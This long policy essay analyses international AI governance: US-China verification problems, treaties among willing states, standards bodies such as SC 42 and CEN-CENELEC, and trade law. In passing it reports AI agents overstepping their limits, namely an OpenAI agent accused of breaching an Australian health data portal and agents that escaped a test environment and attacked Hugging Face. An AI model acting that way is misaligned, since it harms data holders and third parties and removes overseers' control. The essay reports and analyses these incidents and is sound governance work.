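To check a cap on the computing power used for training, American officials would have to know how much Chinese developers use, and much of it is outside China. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, in The Straits Times, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. If that is roughly right, inspectors who visited every legal data centre in China would miss about two-fifths of the total. American restrictions introduced in November may shrink the overseas share, but they could also lead Chinese companies to hide the rest more carefully.

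Good behaviour can't replace inspection, since a government could feign restraint until it was ahead, as Patell and Guest warned. An exit clause that let either side resume training once it had evidence of cheating could still make a training limit less dangerous to accept, because the cheated side would lose only the time before it found out. That would help if cheating took years to produce an advantage, but very little if a few months' lead could be decisive. The clause would also need a standard of evidence. If the standard were low, a government tired of the limit could leave by claiming the other had cheated, and if it were high, the victim might be stuck in the deal while it collected proof.

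Better inspection might not be enough. After Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays on 30 November urging more caution, several prominent Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

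These experts don't speak for their government. But if official thinking is close to theirs, China and the United States would both reject a limit on training even if they could verify it perfectly, because neither wants to slow down. Sacks would then be right about the difficulty but wrong about what is stopping a deal. Gong's incident reports are more promising, since they would give China the domestic system that Triolo thinks the warning channel needs.

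### What other countries would get

A bilateral deal can also be bad for everyone else. The two governments might agree on measures that protect their own laboratories, or settle for a private arrangement and lose interest in a wider one. Smaller states would then have to accept a text they did not help write or go without one.

VOA reports that Australia accused an agent from OpenAI, an American company, of breaching an Australian government health data portal. Even with the warning channel, nothing in the September agreement requires the United States or China to warn Australia if this happens again.

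China and the Netherlands called for international rules on military AI in a joint statement after their foreign ministers met in Beijing, and backed a role for the UN, according to El Balad's Arabic account of a South China Morning Post story (2026). In that account, John Gong, an economist in Beijing, said European countries did not want to be left out of the discussion, even though they are not among the main developers of advanced AI. The Netherlands has more at stake than most because ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, sells machines that Washington wants to keep from China. The statement suggests that the Chinese government is keeping a multilateral route open while it talks to Trump.

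The AI dialogue is also part of the economic talks, so a quarrel about chips or minerals could interrupt it. This nearly happened in November. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry said the new rules violated what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures. The ministry then extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which kept the truce going. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient while the Americans decided what they wanted. A warning channel is most useful when relations are at their worst, so it would be safer under officials who don't also negotiate tariffs.

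Those who want the two powers to go first can fairly reply that a narrow deal does not stop anyone from building a wider one, and that smaller countries would gain from fewer accidents even if they never received a warning. But they originally expected a deal between the two powers to give other governments a text to join, and after two summits there is no such text. The dialogue has no published standards, the military understanding is oral, and the channel is described in one sentence.

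The easiest thing for American and Chinese officials to publish would be their definition of an AI incident. They have to agree on one before the channel between them can work, and publishing it would reveal nothing about either country's models. Other governments could then copy it into their own reporting rules without asking Washington or Beijing for permission.

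## The view that willing states should go ahead without the holdouts

The United States and China have not produced a text that other governments could join, so some of those governments want to write one themselves. This would be forum shifting, which means moving a subject out of any body where a holdout can block it. Governments have done this for three arms treaties since the 1990s. Supporters say that a strong treaty among most states gradually changes what the others do. Critics answer that such a treaty mainly binds governments that were not the problem.

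### Three arms treaties

The landmine protocol that China accepted in 1996 restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them, because the protocol needed consensus and several military powers opposed a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. They negotiated the treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea. The other governments refused, the Americans withdrew, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

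The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. The treaty probably still influenced American policy, though the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the talks began. In 2014 the United States gave up using mines outside the Korean peninsula. Donald Trump cancelled that policy in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, then in 2024 sent mines to Ukraine, where Russia has laid its own on a large scale.

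The treaty has also lost members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 and had all left by February 2026. They had accepted the ban even though Russia refused it, but cited the threat from Russia when they withdrew. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, which has no clause allowing this. Leaders of Estonia, Latvia and Finland have since signed the call for control of frontier AI. A treaty limiting AI could lose members in the same way if they came to believe a rival outside it was gaining a military advantage.

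The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, came about in a similar way. When members of the weapons convention failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban in 2006, Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out. The United States still influenced the text, because its allies insisted on a clause that lets members fight alongside states that use the weapons. The last American manufacturer stopped production in 2016, complaining that political opposition had made exports hard to approve. But the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

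Forum shifting had a drawback here. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker protocol in the old forum, which would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments, mostly supporters of the Dublin treaty, rejected it because they feared it would make newer ones seem acceptable. They may have been right, but their rejection left the countries with the largest stockpiles without even the modest limit those countries had been willing to accept.

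Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty stayed in the UN but switched from seeking consensus to holding a vote. The treaty forbids governments to export weapons they know will be used for genocide or war crimes, and requires them to assess other risks before each sale. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013. Five days later, the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with China, Russia and India among the 23 abstentions. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

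China joined in 2020. Of the three treaties, this is the clearest case of a major power that held back and joined later. It probably gave up little, because each exporter judges its own sales. Joining a year after Trump rejected the treaty also let China look like the more responsible power. Johnston would call this social influence, while Downs and his co-authors would point out that the commitment was shallow.

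### Barrett's threshold

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, described a stronger reason for holdouts to join. Many treaties produce benefits, such as cleaner air, that non-members also receive, so each government would rather let the others pay. A treaty can spread by itself only if joining becomes more attractive as others join. Trade rules, market access and shared technology can have this effect.

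One of his examples is a 1970s convention that required new oil tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks and let members turn away ships that did not comply. Each new member closed more ports to those ships, which gave shipowners and the countries that registered their ships another reason to accept the rule.

Suppose there are 20 countries, one of which is a determined holdout. Joining an AI safety treaty costs each of the others 6, mostly for testing and inspections. In return, a member's companies can sell freely in the other members' markets, and access to each market is worth 0.5. The net gain from joining is therefore 0.5 × *n* − 6, where *n* is the number of other members, so a country breaks even when *n* is 12. The last column adds a cost of 4 for the case where the holdout punishes members by restricting their access to its chips.

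| Other members | Value of market access | Net gain from joining | Net gain if the holdout retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −4 | −8 |
| 8 | 4 | −2 | −6 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| 18 | 9 | 3 | −1 |

Without retaliation, a treaty with eight members would fall apart because each member would be better off outside it. With 14 members, each would gain 0.5 and the next country to join would gain 1, so the treaty would grow until it included all 19 willing countries. Drafters can get past the difficult early stage by having the treaty take effect only after 14 ratifications, so that governments risk nothing by ratifying early.

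The holdout might stay out even then. If it values its lead at 15, access to all 19 markets, worth 9.5, would not be enough. The numbers are invented and real markets differ greatly in size, but a treaty can attract every hesitant country and still not persuade the holdout that prompted it.

The landmine treaty did not meet Barrett's condition, because it gave members no market access that non-members lacked. It spread because most governments could give up mines with little loss and wanted to do the right thing. When five of them came to expect a greater loss, they had no trade benefit to keep them in the treaty.

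### What willing governments have proposed

The widest recent appeal is the Norwegian-Finnish call of September 2026. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that 22 countries adopted it, but the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa also signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland are not on the list.

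In the call, the leaders direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies, and none of them promises a law to enforce it. They also ask governments to coordinate common standards, but describe the proposed institution only vaguely. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that they do not specify which capability thresholds would lead the institution to convene governments.

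Jonas Gahr Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Alexander Stubb also prefers a similar agency, within the UN. But InfoCom reports that he left its form open so that the initiative would not fail because of some governments' reservations about the UN, and that he hopes to bring in the United States and China later. The majority at the 1997 Oslo landmine talks refused to weaken the ban to keep the Americans, whereas Stubb is accommodating holdouts that have not yet shown any interest in joining.

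Seven weeks after the earlier appeal, Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, for a meeting that produced the Paris Call. The text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is more detailed than the appeal. Signatories promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, and agree to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

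Sources disagree about which governments signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* list six: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Government of the Netherlands adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the same nine attended the meeting, so the Dutch list may include governments that attended without signing.

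OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the text, but the US government did not, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Companies can therefore accept commitments that their government has not. However, Google and Meta did not sign, and Stanciuc reports that the text sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak.

Singapore's idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards is at an earlier stage. The Irish Times reported that Vivian Balakrishnan offered it as one option to explore, and added that the world might need an institution to set common technical standards for AI. A framework convention begins with general duties and leaves specific limits to later protocols. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention but never the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on emissions. A holdout could likewise join an AI convention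 and reject its later limits. Members of the climate convention also never agreed on a voting rule for substantive decisions, so they still make them by consensus. A new convention would have to avoid requiring consensus if it was meant to get around a veto.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is the only binding agreement already open for signature. It requires risk and impact assessments and remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate, and it sets principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination. At least 16 countries and the EU have signed, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel, Ukraine and Uruguay. The Biden administration also signed for the United States in 2024, but the treaty does not bind the country unless it ratifies.

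More than two years later, the convention is still not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It is also limited as a safety standard for frontier AI. It excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to national security work. Its full obligations cover public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state may choose how else to address the rest of the private sector. Private companies build nearly all the models that worry the signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call.

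China has not joined the Council of Europe convention or either of the recent calls, and has started its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no testing or reporting duties. The founding members include ten African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* also lists Nicaragua, the remaining member. Roytburg observes that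 no major Western democracy joined and that China presents the body to developing countries as a way to share AI.

### Customers against chips

None of these texts gives members a commercial advantage over outsiders, so none meets Barrett's condition yet. Willing governments could create one through market access. American developers want customers in Europe, Canada, Australia and Singapore. If those governments required independent testing before a model went on sale and accepted each other's results, a company could test once and sell in all of them. Each new member would make that test more valuable. The standard format in the Paris Call could be a first step, although the Call doesn't make testing a condition of sale.

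The main difficulty is that the holdouts control things that members need. American companies supply most of the advanced chips, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries that regulate American technology companies. In the invented example, retaliation raises the number of other members a country needs to break even from 12 to 20. At most 18 are available, so the treaty never grows by itself. If members accepted each other's tests and this cut the cost of joining from 6 to 3, a country would break even with 14 other members despite the retaliation.

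Washington has also begun offering benefits to its partners. Tanner and colleagues report that Pax Silica gained ten members at a summit in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan. The State Department has advertised grants for a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports and later expanding to other members. This is closer to Barrett's mechanism than anything in the safety texts, but it comes from a government that rejects global AI rules. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. A European government that wanted to exclude untested American models would have to consider what it might lose in Pax Silica.

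Europe has some leverage because ASML's machines are essential for making the most advanced chips, including those that American companies design. But the Dutch government would risk its relations with its most important ally if it withheld the machines over testing, and it has shown no sign of wanting to.

Market rules apply when a company sells a model, so they would also miss some dangers, such as the agents that escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July. The Paris Call's promise on shutdown mechanisms does cover training and internal use, but a customer country has no obvious way to check whether a laboratory in California keeps that promise.

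Tests of released models could meet Barrett's condition if enough large markets acted together. Limits on training do not seem to meet it, because the countries with the most advanced developers would bear most of the burden, and each would gain from staying out while its rival joined.

### Rival clubs

Critics worry that going ahead in smaller groups will fragment the rules. Developers might face several incompatible tests, and governments could join whichever group asked least of them. Small foreign ministries would struggle to follow all the groups. Over roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026, AI was on the agenda at the G7, the UN dialogue, two other UN forums and China's conference in Shanghai. Small groups can also neglect their own work. The G7 updated its voluntary reporting framework for AI developers, part of what it calls the Hiroshima process, in May 2026. A month later, its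 leaders' declarations did not mention it, according to Tanner and colleagues.

A more political version of the objection is that the clubs will harden into blocs. China has already made this complaint about American groupings, though its own organisation has no major Western member. But so far governments have not treated membership as exclusive. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan all support the Norwegian-Finnish call and have joined the Shanghai organisation, and Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica. Such countries may just want whatever each group can offer, but they could also introduce one group's reporting format to another.

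Supporters of going ahead argue that a universal forum protects nobody while it is blocked, as the talks on autonomous weapons have been. Their best evidence is the landmine treaty. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the consensus protocol would not have required them to. The argument is convincing for landmines because every mine a member destroys makes some people safer, even if Russia keeps its own. It also holds for AI tests that find a dangerous fault before a model reaches the public. It is much weaker for limits on training, because a treaty that neither the United States nor China joined would cover very few of the largest training runs.

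Fragmentation is also easier to repair for tests than for limits. Two groups that use different tests can later agree to accept each other's results if they have recorded them in comparable ways. The main warning comes from cluster munitions, where members of the stronger treaty helped defeat a weaker rule for the holdouts. If the United States offered a narrow standard at the UN, governments with a stronger one would have to decide whether to let it be adopted.

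Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objects to the whole effort, including a treaty among the willing. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce European AI law and existing laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. The American part of his proposal depends on the United States, the holdout, but the EU could act without a new treaty or anyone else's consent. In the summer of 2026, however, the EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 16 months.

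## The view that engineers can agree where diplomats cannot

The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because engineers had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to meet them. The delay casts some doubt on the popular view that engineers can make progress in AI negotiations while ministers are stuck. The case for that view is that engineers share methods and vocabulary, work on narrow questions, and don't have to sign a treaty. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standards bureau, argued in Geneva in July 2026 that international standards were the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI governance, Stokel-Walker reports. If he is right, governments that want a safety standard could spend less time on the diplomats of a country that is holding out and send a draft to its engineers.

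### From proposal to publication

The main committee for this work is SC 42, which two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies. China's is a government agency, while the American one, ANSI, is a private non-profit that also provides the committee's secretariat. The two countries have one vote each.

The procedure comes from the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, a rulebook that ISO/IEC (2026) reissued this year. "Participating members" are the national bodies that have agreed to work actively in the committee.

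| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote, usually over 12 weeks, on whether to start | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Working draft | Those experts write a text | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee draft | Members comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
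| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final approval | All national bodies vote over six weeks | The same thresholds |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes within six weeks | Nothing more |

Consensus is a less demanding requirement at ISO and IEC than at the UN, where one formal objection blocks a text. The ISO/IEC rules define it as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection meets that description. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they can proceed if they fail, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objector can appeal.

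The voting rules make it hard for one country to block a standard. Abstentions don't count. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, 20 votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the limit on negative votes raises the requirement to 23. A holdout would therefore need seven other members to vote against the draft to block it.

A vote against a draft also counts only if it comes with a technical reason. A national body could not stop a draft just by repeating that its government rejects global governance. It would have to identify a fault in the text, which the drafters could then try to fix. However, an experienced delegation can usually find a technical reason for a political objection.

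Engineers can fail to agree too, and the rules provide for that. A project lapses if it has not reached the final vote after three years, although the committee can get one extension of up to a year. Members can also publish a weaker document called a technical specification, which needs only a two-thirds vote. The rules allow competing specifications on the same subject, so a committee can publish both sides of a disagreement.

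### Choosing a standard and keeping to it

Whether this procedure can settle a dispute depends on why the parties disagree. Suppose countries A and B record AI test results in different formats, and both would save money by using the same one. In each cell below, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
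| A uses B's format | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both countries prefer any shared format to separate ones, and they disagree only about whose to share. Once they share one, neither gains by switching back.

The two sides can still fail to agree. If each has to choose without knowing what the other will do, in the balanced outcome each picks its own format three times in four. They end up with different formats in five cases out of eight, and each can expect 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's format. A committee that tossed a coin would give each an expected 2.5, and its decision would need no enforcement.

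Now suppose the standard is a limit on releasing very capable models.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the limit | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by breaking the limit, and the same is true for B. So both break it and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and publishing a standard does not change the payoffs. A large enough penalty would, but a standards committee has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone.

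In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that scholars of international cooperation had focused too much on dilemmas of this kind. He studied broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and satellite imaging, where governments could often all gain from a common arrangement but fought over which one. Krasner thought that power decided the result. A strong state could influence who took part, who moved first, and what the others stood to lose by refusing.

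A small change to the coordination game illustrates his point. Suppose A's market is so large that keeping its own format is worth 2.5 to it, rather than 1, even if B uses a different one. A will then keep its format whatever B does, and B's best choice is to adopt it, so A's format becomes the standard without a vote. The United States may be in this position on some AI standards because so many other countries use American models.

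### The advantage of being organised

Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, found that economic size was not enough to secure influence over international standards. They surveyed American and European firms that use product standards about when they learned of proposed international standards and how much influence they had over them. European firms tended to hear earlier and have more say, which Mattli and Büthe attributed to national institutions. ISO and the IEC take one member per country, which suits European systems where a single body gathers the views of industry and presents them abroad. The United States had hundreds of competing standards organisations that ANSI only loosely coordinated.

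The survey relied on firms' own accounts of their influence, and it predates AI standards by more than a decade. But its explanation fits some of what has happened since. Arnaud Taddei of Broadcom, who chairs an ITU study group on security, complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was. In China, he said, "they have organized themselves." According to Stokel-Walker, a state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's work on evaluating foundation models, and a new ITU group on embodied AI, the kind that runs robots, also has Chinese leadership.

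American officials seem to have noticed the problem. In May 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a task group to write "zero drafts" on AI testing. These are early texts, made as complete as possible, that NIST will submit to the private sector-led standards process. Submitting the first full draft is one way to move first in Krasner's sense. NIST isn't a neutral technical participant, since the same announcement lists promoting the use of American AI among the aims of the consortium that will do the work.

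### Sorting the AI questions

The two games suggest where engineers are likely to succeed.

| Question | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What terms such as "AI system" mean | Coordination | Everyone gains from a shared vocabulary, and nobody profits by secretly using another |
| How to run tests and record the results | Coordination | Comparable results save repeated work, though a format can favour developers who already use it |
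| What an incident report should contain | Coordination | Governments can combine reports only if they ask for the same details |
| Whether developers must report incidents | Dilemma | A company benefits from staying silent while its rivals admit their failures |
| Which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards | Dilemma | Each developer gains if the threshold stops its rivals but not itself |
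| When a developer must hold back a model | Dilemma | Releasing while the others wait wins customers |

Incident reporting appears in both groups, so people can agree on a form and still get no reports, because a shared definition of an incident doesn't give anyone a reason to report one. According to Tanner and colleagues, New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and the American and Chinese officials setting up a warning channel need a shared definition too.

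A question can also move from one group to the other. If a law requires models to pass a benchmark, choosing the benchmark determines whose models can go on sale, so companies will fight over it. Conversely, once governments have imposed a duty and can enforce it, engineers only have to settle how companies should meet it.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known standard from SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks that an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation has to set an AI policy, assess its AI risks and the possible effects on people and society, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any out. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation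 meets the standard.

The standard leaves the hardest safety decisions to the organisation. It sets no capability threshold, requires no particular test for dangerous abilities, and does not specify when a developer must withhold a model. Each organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if one released a model that the other would have withheld.

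This is what one would expect from the two games. A shared way to manage AI work saves companies and their customers trouble, and no country gives up a lead by accepting it. The certificate may still do some good, since a company that has to write down its risk criteria can't easily claim later that it never considered them.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act gave engineers unusually good conditions for reaching agreement, because legislators had already decided companies' duties. They left CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to write "harmonised" standards explaining how to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the law and, if it approves, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding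 part of the law.

The work still ran late. A timeline in a presentation that the Council of the EU published shows that the Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to apply. CEN and CENELEC then expected to deliver in the second half of 2026, which would have left companies almost no time to prepare.

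Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the committee responsible, which was one of the largest and most diverse in European standards work and so took a long time to reach consensus. He says the AI Act also required things that no existing international standard covered, in areas where there was no settled good practice to write down. He adds that such delays are common in Europe. Manufacturers waited until 2025 for cybersecurity standards under the EU's radio equipment law, and the revision of a cement standard has taken more than a decade.

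To save time, the standards organisations decided in October 2025 that if a draft passed its public enquiry, they could skip the usual final vote and publish it, leaving any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". A smaller drafting group would also finish the most delayed texts. CMS, a law firm, reports that several members of the technical committee warned that these steps could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern is understandable, because companies are more likely to accept a voluntary standard if they believe their own experts had a fair chance to change it.

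The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the first high-risk duties by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It cites the delayed standards and slow preparations by national authorities among the reasons why compliance had become harder than expected.

The first harmonised standard followed almost immediately. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and it took effect on 14 October after the Commission listed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise counted its approval among the summer's "wins". CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it mainly covers how an organisation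 runs its work, which is probably the easiest subject to agree on.

The engineers missed their first deadline by more than a year, even though no government was holding out against the duties during this work. Removing the diplomats therefore doesn't make agreement quick, but it does change the effect of delay. The law remained in place here and companies got extra time to meet it, whereas there is no rule when diplomats fail to agree.

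Standards also attract political attention when they gain legal force. The European Ombudsman has investigated how open and inclusive the AI standards process is, and has sent the European Commission detailed questions about it. People outside the committees had little reason to ask such questions while the standards were optional advice.

### The network that dropped "safety"

Staff at the government institutes that test AI models are a second group of experts who might agree more easily than their ministers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which does not include China, formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

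The institutes have published three joint tests, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, and a larger group tested models in several languages and on cybersecurity in February 2025. The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The United States did not take part in it, and the paper found no later joint test.

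*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the third test. Singapore led one part, in which the institutes tested in nine languages whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their behaviour, and people then assessed it too. Britain led a second part on cybersecurity. The participants said they were less concerned with the models' scores than with learning how to test agents properly. The work is useful, but it doesn't commit any government to act on a bad score.

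In December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) notes. Governments also dropped the word from the summit declaration in New Delhi, two months after the network changed its name.

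This suggests that the network survived by keeping to measurement, though it does not establish that Washington demanded the new name. The US government had rejected global governance of AI at the UN, but the United States was still listed as a member of the network in July 2026, so American diplomats and scientists can evidently have quite different instructions.

The members also jointly published their first guide to best practice in July 2026, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guide explains how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records. It builds on earlier guidance from NIST, so American methods are shaping the network's work even though the United States missed the latest joint test.

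Some apparently simple questions remain open even among these experts. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members at the December 2025 meeting agreed that evaluators should state their objectives and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. But evaluations differ so much that those present did not agree on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, even though a report template is about as close to a pure coordination problem as AI safety gets.

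Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, told Stokel-Walker in July 2026, "It's much more difficult to reach consensus," and described the world as much more fragmented. He was speaking about international cooperation in general, and the article gives no figures. A rise in negative votes in SC 42, or in projects that lapse after three years, would be better evidence. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents.

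Faveri and colleagues mention a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related international standards and say that firms no longer know which ones to follow. In a coordination game, a standard is valuable because others use it, so each new rival makes the existing ones less valuable.

### What trade law adds

Trade law gives international standards more force than their voluntary status suggests. According to the ISO/IEC rulebook, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives them "special status". The agreement requires governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. Regulations that follow the standards and serve a legitimate aim such as safety are presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects must prove otherwise.

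A government can even face a standard that it voted against. In 2002, WTO appeal judges ruled on a dispute between Peru and the EU over which fish could be sold as sardines. They held that an international standard could count under the agreement even if the body that made it had not adopted it by consensus. If a holdout stays away from SC 42, other governments might therefore base their AI rules on a text it did nothing to influence. That gives it a good reason to attend, although it may well then try to weaken the draft.

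The effect on AI safety is limited, however. The agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, for which WTO rules on standards are much looser. Governments can also invoke national security. The WTO's appeal body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges, so a government that loses a dispute can often avoid a final ruling by appealing.

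The agreement also doesn't oblige any government to regulate. It restrains the EU, which has detailed AI rules that other countries could challenge, far more than a government that refuses to adopt any. That government is more likely to face pressure from its own exporters, since Metzger points out that international standards give a company access to markets.

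## Does a stated refusal show a government's real limit?

A public refusal alone doesn't show a government's real limit, the worst deal it would still accept, because governments with very different limits often have good reasons to say the same thing. A government can even reject an AI standard that its own exporters want and its engineers helped to write. Other negotiators still have to work out where the limit is. A change of wording or a modest concession may be enough if the government would accept more than it says, but the next round will fail if its stated position is its real limit.

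### Reasons to refuse an acceptable deal

The simplest reason for a government to refuse a standard it could accept is to get better terms. If it admits that it could accept compulsory incident reporting, it loses the chance to get chips, market access or softer wording in return. Governments have bluffed about more dangerous matters. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. They stayed, and by May 1959 he had withdrawn the ultimatum, according to *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018).

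A refusal may also be meant for voters. Katagiri and Min cite Richard Nixon's November 1969 speech asking Americans to support "peace with honor" in Vietnam. The North Vietnamese heard it too, and accused him of undermining the secret peace talks. Foreign delegations likewise hear what a president tells a domestic audience about AI regulation, and they can't easily tell which parts are meant for them.

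Members of a bloc often repeat a common line that none of them would have chosen alone. The Group of 77 and China talks mainly about inclusion and access to computing power, yet three members, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish call for compulsory safety testing. Anyone who inferred their limits from the group's Geneva statement would have underestimated how much regulation they were prepared to support.

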